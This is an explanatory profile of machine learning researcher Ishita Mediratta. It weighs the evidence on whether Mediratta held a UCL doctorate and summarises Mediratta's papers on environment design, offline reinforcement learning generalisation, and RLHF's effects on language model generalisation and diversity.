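# Ishita Mediratta: career and research on reinforcement learning and language models

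## Who is Ishita Mediratta, and was there a doctorate at UCL?

Ishita Mediratta is a machine learning researcher at Meta who studies how trained systems perform in situations their training did not cover. Mediratta joined the company in September 2021 as an AI resident, a fixed-term research post that does not lead to a degree. The post was in London at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and Mediratta later moved to FAIR in New York. Mediratta's best-known papers from these years are about agents that learn by trial and error and, from 2023, large language models.

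Mediratta's latest dated affiliation is from March 2026. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents that run machine learning experiments, lists Mediratta under "FAIR at Meta". Meta's research site has an entry for the paper, dated 16 April 2026, that names Mediratta as an author but gives no job titles. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 February, lists Mediratta under Meta Superintelligence Labs instead. This is probably not a change of job, because three other people (Jean-Christophe Gagnon-Audet, Kelvin Niu and Michael Shvartsman) co-wrote both papers and their affiliations differ in the same way. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the umbrella organisation under which Meta put its AI teams, including FAIR, in 2025.

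No first-hand source shows that Mediratta did a doctorate at University College London (UCL), or studied or taught there at all. Several of Mediratta's co-authors did study or teach there.

### Education and first papers

Mediratta has an undergraduate degree in computer science from BITS Pilani, a technical university in India. The outline of what followed comes from Mediratta's own home page as of 21 September 2025.

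In the summer of 2020, Mediratta interned with Christophe Dessimoz, a computational biologist at the University of Lausanne. Dessimoz's group works on OMA, a public database of orthologs, which are genes in different species that descend from a single gene in the species' last common ancestor. Biologists use orthologs to apply what they know about a gene in one species to its counterpart in another. Mediratta is the fourth of twelve authors on the paper describing the database's 2021 release, which had a rebuilt website, data on conserved isoforms (variant proteins that one gene can produce) and reconstructions of the order of genes in ancestral genomes.

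Mediratta then spent a year at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, writing an undergraduate thesis under Katerina Fragkiadaki on 3D computer vision and language grounding, which means linking a phrase to the thing in a scene that it refers to. Mediratta and Fragkiadaki also worked together on two papers on these subjects.

The first, CoCoNets, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Given one view of a scene, the network assigns a list of numbers, called a feature vector, to any point in three-dimensional space, including points hidden from the camera, such as those on the far side of a chair. It learns without human labels by predicting what the scene's features would be from a second viewpoint. Training makes the prediction more similar to the features computed from the real second view and less similar to those of unrelated points. The resulting features helped with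 tracking objects and detecting them in 3D. Shamit Lal and Mihir Prabhudesai share first authorship, and Mediratta is third of five authors.

BeautyDETR, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, finds the object described by a phrase such as "the chair by the window". In most earlier systems, a detector proposed a set of boxes and a second model picked the one that fitted the phrase, so the second model couldn't pick correctly if the detector had missed the object. BeautyDETR uses a detector's boxes only as hints. It combines them with the phrase and the scene to predict its own box, so it can still find an object the detector missed. The method works on ordinary images and on point clouds, which are 3D scans made of measured points. Ayush Jain and Nikolaos Gkanatsios contributed equally as first authors, and Mediratta was third of four. The preprint came out in December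 2021, when Mediratta was already at Meta.

Two more papers date from the same period, and Mediratta's home page lists an oral presentation for each at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. *LipARELU* (Mediratta, Saha and Mathur, 2021) deals with training networks that use A-ReLU, a variant of the standard activation function ReLU. (An activation function is the formula that turns a unit's input into its output; ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero.) The "Lip" stands for Lipschitz. A Lipschitz constant is a cap on how fast a function can change, and it can be used to work out how large a step a training procedure can take without overshooting. *LipARELU* is the only one of the five early papers with Mediratta as first author.

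The other conference paper, on which Mediratta is the third of eight authors, describes a scaled-down model of a network in the brain's cortex. The team ran it on SpiNNaker, a computer designed at the University of Manchester to simulate large numbers of nerve cells at once. They used Izhikevich's neuron model, which needs little computation because it reproduces many of the firing patterns of real cells with only two equations.

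dblp's *Ishita Mediratta*, an author entry in a public bibliography of computer science, has all five papers. None of them is about reinforcement learning, the subject that Mediratta took up at Meta.

### The residency in London

Mediratta describes the residency as work with Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel on the "systematic generalization" of reinforcement learning agents.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. For example, an agent in a maze sees the walls around it, chooses a direction, moves, and receives a reward if it reaches the exit. At first its moves are close to random. Over many attempts, training makes the moves that tended to lead to the exit more likely, and nobody has to tell the agent which move was right at each step.

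This training changes the policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the system uses to choose its next action. A policy takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. The term also covers language models, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word.

The generalisation gap is the policy's performance on situations like those in training minus its performance on new ones. If an agent trains on 200 mazes and then solves 90% of them but only 60% of mazes it has never seen, the gap is 30 percentage points, which suggests that the agent has partly memorised the training mazes. An agent with a small gap can still perform poorly. One that solves 50% of the training mazes and 45% of new ones has a gap of 5 points, but it does worse on new mazes than the first agent.

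This work led to a 2023 paper on generating training environments automatically and a 2024 paper on agents that learn from recorded behaviour. Mediratta was also second author of a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fine-tunes a language model to score well with a second model trained on human preferences.

Raileanu was Mediratta's colleague at Meta during the residency. According to Raileanu's CV, published in February 2026, Raileanu finished a doctorate at New York University in September 2021 and started at Meta in October, a month after Mediratta. Raileanu did not have an appointment at UCL until September 2023, and left Meta for Google DeepMind in May 2025.

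Mediratta has not published a date for the end of the residency or for the move to New York. The home page lists news from newest to oldest, and "Moved from London to NYC!" appears above the item on two papers accepted for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). That puts the move between early 2024 and September 2025, by which time Mediratta was working at FAIR in New York on foundation models (large general-purpose models) for multimodal data, such as text and images.

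### The UCL question

If Mediratta was ever a doctoral student at UCL, it would probably have been during the London years. This is plausible, because other people combined a UCL doctorate with work at FAIR. Raileanu's CV describes four mentees as "PhD Student, FAIR", each with the year 2022. Three of them (Minqi Jiang, Mikayel Samvelyan and Yingchen Xu) were then doctoral students in the same UCL group, the Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge Lab (UCL DARK), which specialises in reinforcement learning.

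Mediratta is also on Raileanu's list, for 2022, with a different description, "AI Resident, FAIR". This is the best single piece of evidence on the question, because Raileanu supervised the work and listed doctoral students in a separate section. That section names two people, Nathan Herr at UCL and Alisia Lupidi at Oxford and Meta.

An entry for 2022 cannot rule out a doctorate that began later. The RLHF paper, from October 2023, lists Mediratta under Meta. A March 2026 paper by Hambardzumyan and colleagues lists Karen Hambardzumyan and Edan Toledo under both FAIR and UCL, but Mediratta only under FAIR. A doctoral student could leave a university off a paper written for an employer, but there was evidently no rule against naming one, since two of her co-authors listed UCL.

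Mediratta's home page is further evidence against a doctorate. It lists the degree at BITS Pilani, the thesis year at Carnegie Mellon, the residency and the job in New York, but no doctorate, finished or in progress. Parts of the page are out of date, since the publication list lacks the two ICLR papers announced in the news items. Still, the biography mentions a three-day summer school, so it would be odd for it to omit several years of doctoral study. As of March 2026, dblp also lists no thesis under *Ishita Mediratta*, but this is weak evidence because its coverage of theses is patchy and it would not include an unfinished doctorate.

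Mediratta's name does not appear on the UCL DARK Lab's list of members as it stood in December 2025 or February 2026. The list looks fairly complete. It includes current doctoral students, "affiliated" students shared with other supervisors, a visiting student, master's students, and former doctoral students going back to 2019, so someone who had spent years in the group would very likely be on it. But the lab could have omitted someone by mistake or removed someone who left early, and the list doesn't cover UCL's other research groups.

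Another weakness is that both versions of the list come from mirrors, copies of the lab's site on unrelated web addresses. The UCL DARK Lab's own front page from April 2024 describes the group and gives its news but does not list members. The mirrors match independent statements where the two can be compared. For example, Raileanu claims the title of honorary lecturer at UCL and advises doctoral students with the lab, and the mirrored list names Raileanu as an honorary lecturer and Herr as an affiliated student. There is no particular reason to distrust the mirrors, but they are weaker evidence than Raileanu's CV.

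The evidence makes a UCL doctorate unlikely, and no first-hand source supports one. Mediratta is best described as a former AI resident at FAIR and, as of March 2026, a researcher there.

Mediratta does have a connection with UCL DARK, through collaborators. Rocktäschel, who leads the lab, was one of the two supervisors of Mediratta's residency. The lab lists three other faculty members, Raileanu, Edward Grefenstette and Jack Parker-Holder, all with honorary posts. All four faculty members have written at least one paper with Mediratta, as have two of the lab's former doctoral students, Jiang (2019 to 2023) and Robert Kirk (2020 to 2025).

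Any description of Mediratta as a UCL student may come from confusion with Kirk. Kirk interned at FAIR under Raileanu in 2022, working on fine-tuning language models, and later became first author of the RLHF paper, with Mediratta listed second. In February 2024 the lab announced the paper's acceptance by ICLR among its own news. A reader who saw the paper there, or who remembered that its first author was a doctoral student at UCL, could easily have thought that student was Mediratta. This is an inference from the author list and the announcement, and nobody has documented such a mix-up.

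## What did the reinforcement learning papers from the Meta residency find?

Mediratta is first author of two reinforcement learning papers from the residency, both about agents acting in environments they did not train in. The 2023 paper presents fixes to a method that generates training environments automatically, which made it perform roughly as well as competing methods. The 2024 paper showed that agents that learn from recordings do worse in new environments than agents that learn from their own practice, and that adding recordings from new environments helps far more than adding recordings from the same ones.

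### How PAIRED builds training levels

Generating thousands of random mazes can stop an agent from memorising the ones it trains on, but many of these mazes teach it little because they are too easy or have no solution. Unsupervised environment design (UED) automatically generates training environments suited to an agent's current abilities. Researchers usually frame it as a game in which a "teacher" proposes environments, or levels, and a "student" trains on them.

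In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which rewards the teacher for the student's regret. Regret on a level is the score of the best possible policy minus the student's own score. If the teacher were rewarded whenever the student failed, it would learn to wall off the exit, but an impossible level has no regret because the best policy fails there too. Nobody knows the best possible score on a new level, so PAIRED estimates it using the score of a second student. This second student is called the antagonist, and the one the researchers want to improve is the protagonist.

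One round of training in a maze goes like this:

1. The teacher, itself a neural network, places walls one at a time in a 13-by-13 grid, then chooses the exit and the starting point.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The antagonist's average score minus the protagonist's gives the estimated regret.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The students learn to score higher, and the teacher learns to build mazes with more regret.

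A student that reaches the exit in T steps scores 1 − T/250, and one that never reaches it scores 0. If the antagonist needs 50 steps and the protagonist 200, they score 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher's reward is the difference, 0.6. The teacher would get no reward if the exit were walled off, since both students would score 0, or if the maze were empty and both crossed it in 10 steps, since both would score 0.96. Once the protagonist has learned to solve the original maze in 75 steps, it scores 0.7 and the teacher's reward falls to 0.1, so the teacher has to find a different maze.

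Regret also gives the teacher a larger reward for shorter problems. If the protagonist fails completely, a maze that takes the antagonist 50 steps earns the teacher 0.8, but one that takes 150 steps earns only 0.4. This pushes the teacher towards the simplest levels that the protagonist can't yet solve, and the levels should get harder as the protagonist improves. In theory, if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three networks can gain by changing its policy alone, the protagonist's worst regret on any level is as small as possible.

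### Why the teacher failed, and the repairs

In practice, PAIRED did much worse than the theory suggests. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the difficulty of training the teacher. A maze has more than 169 settings, and the teacher gets a single reward after choosing them all, with no indication of which walls helped. The students also keep changing, so a maze that once gave the teacher a high reward may later give it none.

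The team showed two ways training broke down. In mazes, the teacher settled too early on a narrow range of designs, a problem called entropy collapse (entropy measures how random a policy's choices are). Its mazes became increasingly empty, and the protagonist never learned to navigate. In a car-racing game, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early. The teacher could then collect regret from simple round tracks that only the antagonist could drive, so it had no incentive to build harder ones. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive the round tracks.

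Mediratta and colleagues tried three changes:

- An entropy bonus gives the teacher and both students a small extra reward for keeping their choices varied. PAIRED's default settings for mazes and racing had this bonus at zero.
- A cloning term penalises the protagonist for choosing differently from the antagonist, so that it copies a student that can already do the level. In a two-way version, the antagonist copies the protagonist as well.
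- A search replaces the learned teacher. It makes random edits to earlier levels and keeps those with high regret.

The main competing methods have no learned teacher. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random and replays those with the highest estimated regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) recast PLR as a form of environment design, and the 2023 paper uses that version, Robust PLR. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small random changes to the levels it replays.

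After training on generated levels, the racing agents drove 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, and the maze agents attempted 12 test mazes. The maze agents had trained with either a fixed budget of 25 walls or a random budget of 0 to 60.

| Training environment | Original PAIRED | Entropy bonus | Bonus and one-way cloning | Bonus and two-way cloning | Replay method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
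| Car racing (average score) | 26 | 498 | 386 | 641 | 531 (Robust PLR) |
| Mazes, 25 walls (share solved) | 24% | 45% | 59% | 39% | 64% (Robust PLR) |
| Mazes, 0 to 60 walls (share solved) | 21% | 52% | 47% | 45% | 61% (ACCEL) |

According to the abstract, the repaired PAIRED can "match or exceed" the best methods. That is clearly true for car racing, where the version with two-way cloning beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 tracks. In the mazes, every version in the table scored below the replay method on average, though the best were close enough that variation between training runs could explain the difference.

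The entropy bonus was the most reliable repair to PAIRED. Cloning without a high entropy bonus solved 18% of the 25-wall mazes, less than the original PAIRED. Two-way cloning was best on the tracks but worst of the three repaired versions in both sets of mazes, so anyone using PAIRED in a new environment would probably have to try several versions.

Mediratta and colleagues chose their settings partly by the scores on three of the 20 test tracks and three of the 12 test mazes. This may have slightly inflated the repaired versions' scores, but their lead in car racing is far too wide and consistent for it to matter there.

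One combination did slightly better than ACCEL in the mazes, solving 79% against 75%, but it used the random-edit search, so this is not evidence for a learned teacher. The gap is also smaller than the difference between two sets of ACCEL runs, which solved 61% and 75%. In a further test with a two-legged walking robot, a combination of all three changes did better than ACCEL at pits and stumps but worse on stairs and rough ground.

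The team hoped that these results would make learned teachers a leading approach again. Limited evidence suggests that this has not happened. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for testing automated algorithm discovery, includes tasks on environment design. Its starting code for that subject comes from a 2024 method that generates levels at random, scores them, and trains the agent on a mixture of high-scoring and random levels.

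### Learning from recordings

Agents in PAIRED learn by practising in the environment, which is called online reinforcement learning. Such practice can be dangerous or expensive in healthcare or driving, so researchers also train agents offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Mediratta, Qingfei You, Minqi Jiang and Roberta Raileanu, compared the main offline methods with online learning. Mediratta and You contributed equally.

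Behavioural cloning, the simplest offline method, trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each situation, without using the rewards. If the recorded player walks into a certain trap one time in five, the policy will do so about as often.

Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded rewards to estimate each action's value, meaning the total reward likely to follow it, so it can learn to avoid the trap. But it has to guess the values of actions that nobody took in the recordings, and a policy that always picks the highest value will tend to pick the most over-optimistic guess. The methods in the paper therefore build in some caution, or pessimism. BCQ only allows actions that the data supports in the given situation, CQL adds a penalty that counteracts inflated values, and IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

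Sequence modelling uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the episode so far. The Decision Transformer also takes as input how much reward is still to come. At test time, the researchers set this number to the highest possible return to prompt the model to play as well as possible. The paper's other sequence model, BCT, is behavioural cloning with access to the history.

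Most earlier datasets for offline learning came from a single environment, so agents trained and tested in the same place. Mediratta and colleagues built a benchmark that separates the two, using two existing simulators:

- Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that can generate unlimited levels. The benchmark uses 200 levels of each game for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for testing.
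- WebShop is a simulated online shop with more than a million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a written description. The split is 398 descriptions for training, 54 for choosing settings and 500 for testing.

The Procgen recordings come from agents trained online for 25 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They include expert sets of 1 million and 10 million steps, a 1-million-step set that mixes expert play with play half as good, and a 25-million-step log of an agent's whole training. The WebShop data consists of 452 human shopping sessions and sets of 100 to 10,000 sessions by an imperfect agent.

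### How the offline methods did

Averaged over the 16 games, PPO beat every offline method on both training levels and new ones. The paper shows PPO's scores on new levels only in charts but prints the offline methods' scores in full. The table lists scores for four games, with training levels first and new levels second. All methods learned from the 1-million-step expert set.

| Game | Expert's score in the recordings | Behavioural cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
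|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.5 | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 7.0 → 2.2 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Climber | 8.5 | 8.3 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 3.6 | 1.9 → 1.0 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Heist | 8.0 | 7.8 → 2.4 | 7.3 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 0.4 | 5.0 → 0.6 |
| StarPilot | 27.7 | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 26.4 → 22.4 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

Behavioural cloning had the highest average score on new levels in 12 of the 16 games. An offline reinforcement learning method scored highest in the other four (BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot). Cloning also had the best overall result on the mixed recordings, which was more surprising because offline reinforcement learning is meant to learn from imperfect play. The team checked for faulty code by training and testing the methods on the same single level. In that test, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games when trained on mixed recordings, as earlier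 studies had found.

Better generalisation only partly explains cloning's lead. In Climber, CQL has a generalisation gap of 0.9 points and cloning has a gap of 3.4, yet cloning scores five times as much on new levels because it learned the game much better during training. On the mixed recordings, all the methods had similar gaps on average, so cloning scored higher mainly because it did better on the training levels.

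The comparison with PPO is not quite even, because PPO practised for 25 million steps while the offline agents learned from 1 million recorded steps. But lack of data doesn't seem to be the main reason for the difference. The offline agents improved only slightly when given 10 million expert steps. When they learned from up to 10 million steps recorded during PPO's own training, their scores were near or below zero on the paper's normalised scale, even on the training levels.

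In WebShop, behavioral cloning again beat BCQ and CQL on new descriptions. The team did not run an online agent there, so the finding that offline learning does worse than online learning comes only from the video games.

### More data or more varied data

Mediratta and colleagues tested the effects of variety and quantity separately. They first kept the expert set at 1 million steps and spread it over more levels, from 200 up to 100,000. Scores on training levels barely changed, but scores on new levels rose for every method, so the gap between the two shrank. They then kept the levels at 200 and raised the steps from 1 million to 10 million. Scores rose slightly on both kinds of level, and the gap stayed about the same.

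For each number of levels, the team trained a new PPO expert on those levels and recorded its play. An expert trained on 100,000 levels probably has more general habits than one trained on 200, and a clone could pick these up. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of levels and how much from the expert.

The WebShop results also suggest that more variety helps only up to a point. The larger sets contained more descriptions as well as more sessions. Scores rose sharply by 500 sessions but changed little between 500 and 10,000.

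Wang, Yang and colleagues later derived an upper limit on how far an offline agent can fall short in new environments, in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One part of the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of training environments, so four times as many environments halve it, but more recordings from the same environments don't change it. The other part depends on how well the recordings cover good behaviour. This fits the Procgen pattern, although the proof is for two new algorithms that keep each environment's recordings separate.

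Experiments with teams of agents that have to cooperate also support this. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) found that training on several tasks instead of one made scores on unseen tasks 3.2 times as high on average. In a simulated warehouse, adding recordings of the same tasks improved scores on those tasks but only slightly improved scores on new ones.

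### Is cloning really better, and why?

The 2024 benchmark's finding that cloning generalises better than offline reinforcement learning has held up less well and is probably not a general rule. Hidaoui and colleagues report the opposite result, especially on recordings of mixed quality. Their agents all used the same sequence model and differed only in the training objective, so the network can't explain the difference in performance. Their setting did differ from the benchmark's, with several agents per task and at most ten training tasks per environment.

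Part of the 2024 result has a well-known explanation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Sergey Levine and colleagues, describes how one mistake can take an agent into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more mistakes. In the worst case, making an episode ten times as long multiplies the error by a hundred, compared with ten for an agent that learns online. This argument is about cloning, so it helps explain why learning from recordings is worse than practice, but not why offline reinforcement learning does worse than cloning.

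One such reason, from Wang and colleagues, is that offline reinforcement learning treats recordings from several environments as coming from one average environment if they aren't labeled by environment, and finds the best policy for that average. In their example, two environments look identical and offer three actions. The first action earns 1 in one environment and loses 1 in the other, the third does the reverse, and the middle action earns 0.5 on average. The recorded players knew which environment they were in and nearly always chose the action that paid 1. In the pooled recordings the first and third actions always pay, so the agent learns to choose between them and averages 0 instead of the 0.5 it would earn from the middle action.

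The example shows how offline reinforcement learning can fail, but it doesn't show cloning succeeding. A clone would copy the same two actions about equally often and also average roughly 0. The example also fits Procgen imperfectly, because a Procgen agent sees an image of its level and so has some information about where it is.

Mediratta and colleagues suggested pessimism as a different reason, but did not test it. Offline reinforcement learning avoids actions that aren't in its training data, so in an unfamiliar level it may fall back on a poor choice, whereas a clone does whatever suited the most similar situation in training. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, also found that much of the trouble arose in unfamiliar situations. Offline policies were often already good in situations like the recorded ones but went wrong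 in new ones, and recordings with wider coverage helped even when the play was worse. However, they did not study new environments or single out pessimism as the cause.

In July 2026, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer published the most direct challenge to the pessimism explanation, *Generalization in offline RL*. They argue that the pattern of pessimism matters, not the amount. Their test case is a robot arm with two joints that has to reach a target at the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and can be anywhere on the circle during testing. Rotating the scene doesn't change which movements are right. If pessimism lowers the values in the same way at all four points, a network can still learn that rotation is irrelevant. But if it lowers them unevenly, perhaps because the recordings cover some points better than others, the network learns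 false differences between them.

They proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks, under strict assumptions, and then tested it on ordinary networks. When the pessimism was even and lowered values by up to 10, the arm scored 0.99 out of 1 in new positions. When it was uneven and lowered values by at most 0.1, the arm scored 0.73, despite a perfect score in training.

Their remedy is to show the network rotated copies of the recorded situations and penalise it for responding differently to them. This raised IQL's score in new positions from 0.49 to 0.98 with expert recordings from a single position, and from 0.32 to 0.85 with the poorest recordings.

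Weltevrede and colleagues accept the 2024 finding that current offline methods generalise badly, and their results are evidence against the idea that too much caution is the reason. They also suggest another way variety could help, since recordings from more levels might make the pessimism more even. But they tested only the arm, where they knew the relevant symmetry in advance. No simple rotation turns one Procgen level into another, and it is still unknown whether uneven pessimism explains the Procgen scores.

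## What did the RLHF paper find, and what was Mediratta's part in it?

Mediratta was the second of seven authors on *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023), which compares ways to fine-tune language models. Models trained with RLHF gave better answers than models that had only imitated examples, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But in summarisation, an RLHF model's answers to any one prompt were much more alike than those of the imitation-only models.

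According to the paper's contribution statement, Kirk led the project, designed and ran most of the experiments and wrote much of the text. Mediratta "assisted with programming and running the RLHF training experiments". Christoforos Nalmpantis and Eric Hambro wrote earlier versions of the training code, Jelena Luketina helped with evaluations, and Grefenstette and Raileanu advised. Mediratta probably worked on the summarisation experiments, because the team took its instruction-following models ready-made from another project, AlpacaFarm. All seven authors discussed the experiments and edited the paper, so its recommendations are their joint view and don't show what Mediratta personally thinks about alignment or safety.

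### How the models were trained

The team started with LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and trained it to summarise Reddit posts in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, in this case about 120,000 posts with summaries. It makes each word of the example more likely, given the post and the words before it.
2. Reward modelling trains a second copy of LLaMA to give any summary a score. It learns from about 64,000 pairs of summaries in which a person had marked the better one. The difference between two scores corresponds to a predicted preference, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary.
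3. Reinforcement learning lets the SFT model write its own summaries and makes those with a high reward more likely. The algorithm is PPO, which also trained the online agents in Mediratta's offline-learning paper.

The reward in the last stage is

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

where x is the post, y is the summary and RM is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model being trained (π_RL) has moved from the SFT model (π_SFT), and β, set to 0.05, is the weight of this penalty. For a single summary, the usual estimate of the KL term is the logarithm of how many times likelier the summary has become. If training has made it 100 times likelier, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

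The paper also tested best-of-16 sampling, which skips the reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This helps separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of training against it, but generating each answer takes 16 times as much computation.

Kirk and colleagues point out that SFT is a form of behavioural cloning. RLHF adds practice, so their comparison resembles the one between learning from recordings and learning from practice in video games, though the paper does not test whether practice explains its results.

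### Did RLHF generalise better?

For summarisation, the out-of-distribution (OOD) test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, the familiar test set contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training data. One OOD set, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from other public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, which the team made, contains instructions with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

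GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference, which was a human summary or an answer from an older OpenAI model. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

RLHF and best-of-16 both beat SFT on all five test sets. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarisation and worse at following instructions.

The results for the generalisation gap were weaker. In summarisation, the gap was similar for all three methods. It was also similar on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions. According to the abstract, RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger", but this trend depends heavily on one test set.

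That test set may not be the largest shift either. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared the test and training prompts and concluded that Sequential Instructions is harder than the training data but not very different in wording. They also trained new models from LLaMA 7B and used the same instruction sets. On factual accuracy and completeness, their PPO model lost about 2 points on Sequential Instructions, while their SFT model lost nothing. On AlpacaEval, PPO lost 17 to 19 points and SFT about 14. Their training data included safety examples and their judge assessed factuality instead of overall preference, so these results do not refute the 2023 result, but they suggest that RLHF's advantage on the hardest set was not mainly about getting facts right.

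Another limit is that the paper relied on GPT-4 as a judge. On existing sets of human preferences, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, roughly 70% of the time for Reddit posts and 66% for news. For each summarisation model and test set, the team also had two people rate each of 25 outputs. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference in 24% of cases and the SFT summary in 8%, while the human raters preferred each model's summary in 30%. This sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the human ratings don't support RLHF's lead on news.

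In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a better check by repeating the Reddit-to-news test with newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and using GPT-5-nano as the judge. They tested PPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model, trained only on Reddit data, won against human summaries.

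| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, Reddit → news | OLMo 3 7B, Reddit → news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 → 36.1 | 43.1 → 39.0 |
| PPO | 44.3 → 59.7 | 48.2 → 41.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6 → 58.8 | 51.1 → 42.8 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT on news with both models, as in 2023, although the lead was small for OLMo. GRPO had a smaller generalisation gap than SFT for Llama (4 points against 24) but a larger one for OLMo (8 against 4). Oddly, Llama trained with PPO did better on news than on the Reddit posts it was trained on, perhaps partly because unstable training made it forget the Reddit style.

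### How much diversity was lost?

Output diversity can mean variation among a model's outputs for the same input (per-input diversity) or for different inputs (across-input diversity). Suppose a model summarises one post about a lost cat and another about a bad landlord, several times each. If the cat summaries are all nearly identical, and so are the landlord summaries, per-input diversity is low. Across-input diversity can still be high, because the two posts get different summaries. It falls if the model uses the same phrases or themes whatever the post is about.

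Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. For per-input diversity they scored each set of 16 and averaged the results, and for across-input diversity they took one summary from each post and scored those 500 together. They used three measures:

- EAD, for wording, counts distinct words and short phrases, with a correction for length.
- Sentence-BERT, for meaning, turns each summary into a list of numbers and measures how dissimilar the lists are.
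- NLI, for logic, uses a language model to detect whether sentences contradict or imply each other. More contradictions give a higher score.

RLHF made LLaMA's outputs for the same input much less diverse in wording and meaning, and its outputs across different inputs slightly less diverse on both measures. Logical diversity hardly changed. Best-of-16 outputs were about as diverse across inputs as SFT outputs, or more so, which suggests that reinforcement learning caused the loss, not simply the use of a reward model.

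The paper shows the LLaMA scores in charts but prints figures for OPT, an older family of Meta models that the team trained on subsets of the Reddit data. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
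| Logic (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The loss of per-input diversity was very large in OPT models of every size. The loss of across-input diversity was clear in the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, but absent in the largest. The paper calls its across-input result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike even for different prompts, but these figures support that effect much less strongly than the per-input one.

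All of these results are for summarisation. In its first tests on instruction following, the team found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because the measures suit short texts. Janiak and colleagues later reported a weaker version of the same pattern for instruction following. Most preference-based methods, including PPO, produced less diverse outputs than SFT as measured by Sentence-BERT, but the differences were small when averaged over three measures.

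Karouzos and colleagues also found a loss of diversity in summarisation with Llama 3.1. Diversity in meaning was 0.46 after SFT and 0.24 after DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When the training data came from a larger "teacher" model, diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO and similar methods, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, so reinforcement learning preserved more diversity than DPO and similar methods, at least with this kind of data.

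### The puzzle of the KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues tried several weights for the KL penalty and found that higher penalties lowered per-input diversity further and generally made the summaries worse. A higher penalty would be expected to increase diversity, because it keeps the model closer to the SFT model, whose answers are more varied. They did not explain the result. The trend could not continue indefinitely, since a large enough penalty would keep the model almost identical to the SFT model.

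Later work mostly supports the original expectation. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the penalty preserves some of the starting model's diversity but lowers accuracy in training, and that this tradeoff is worthwhile only if the starting model is already capable.

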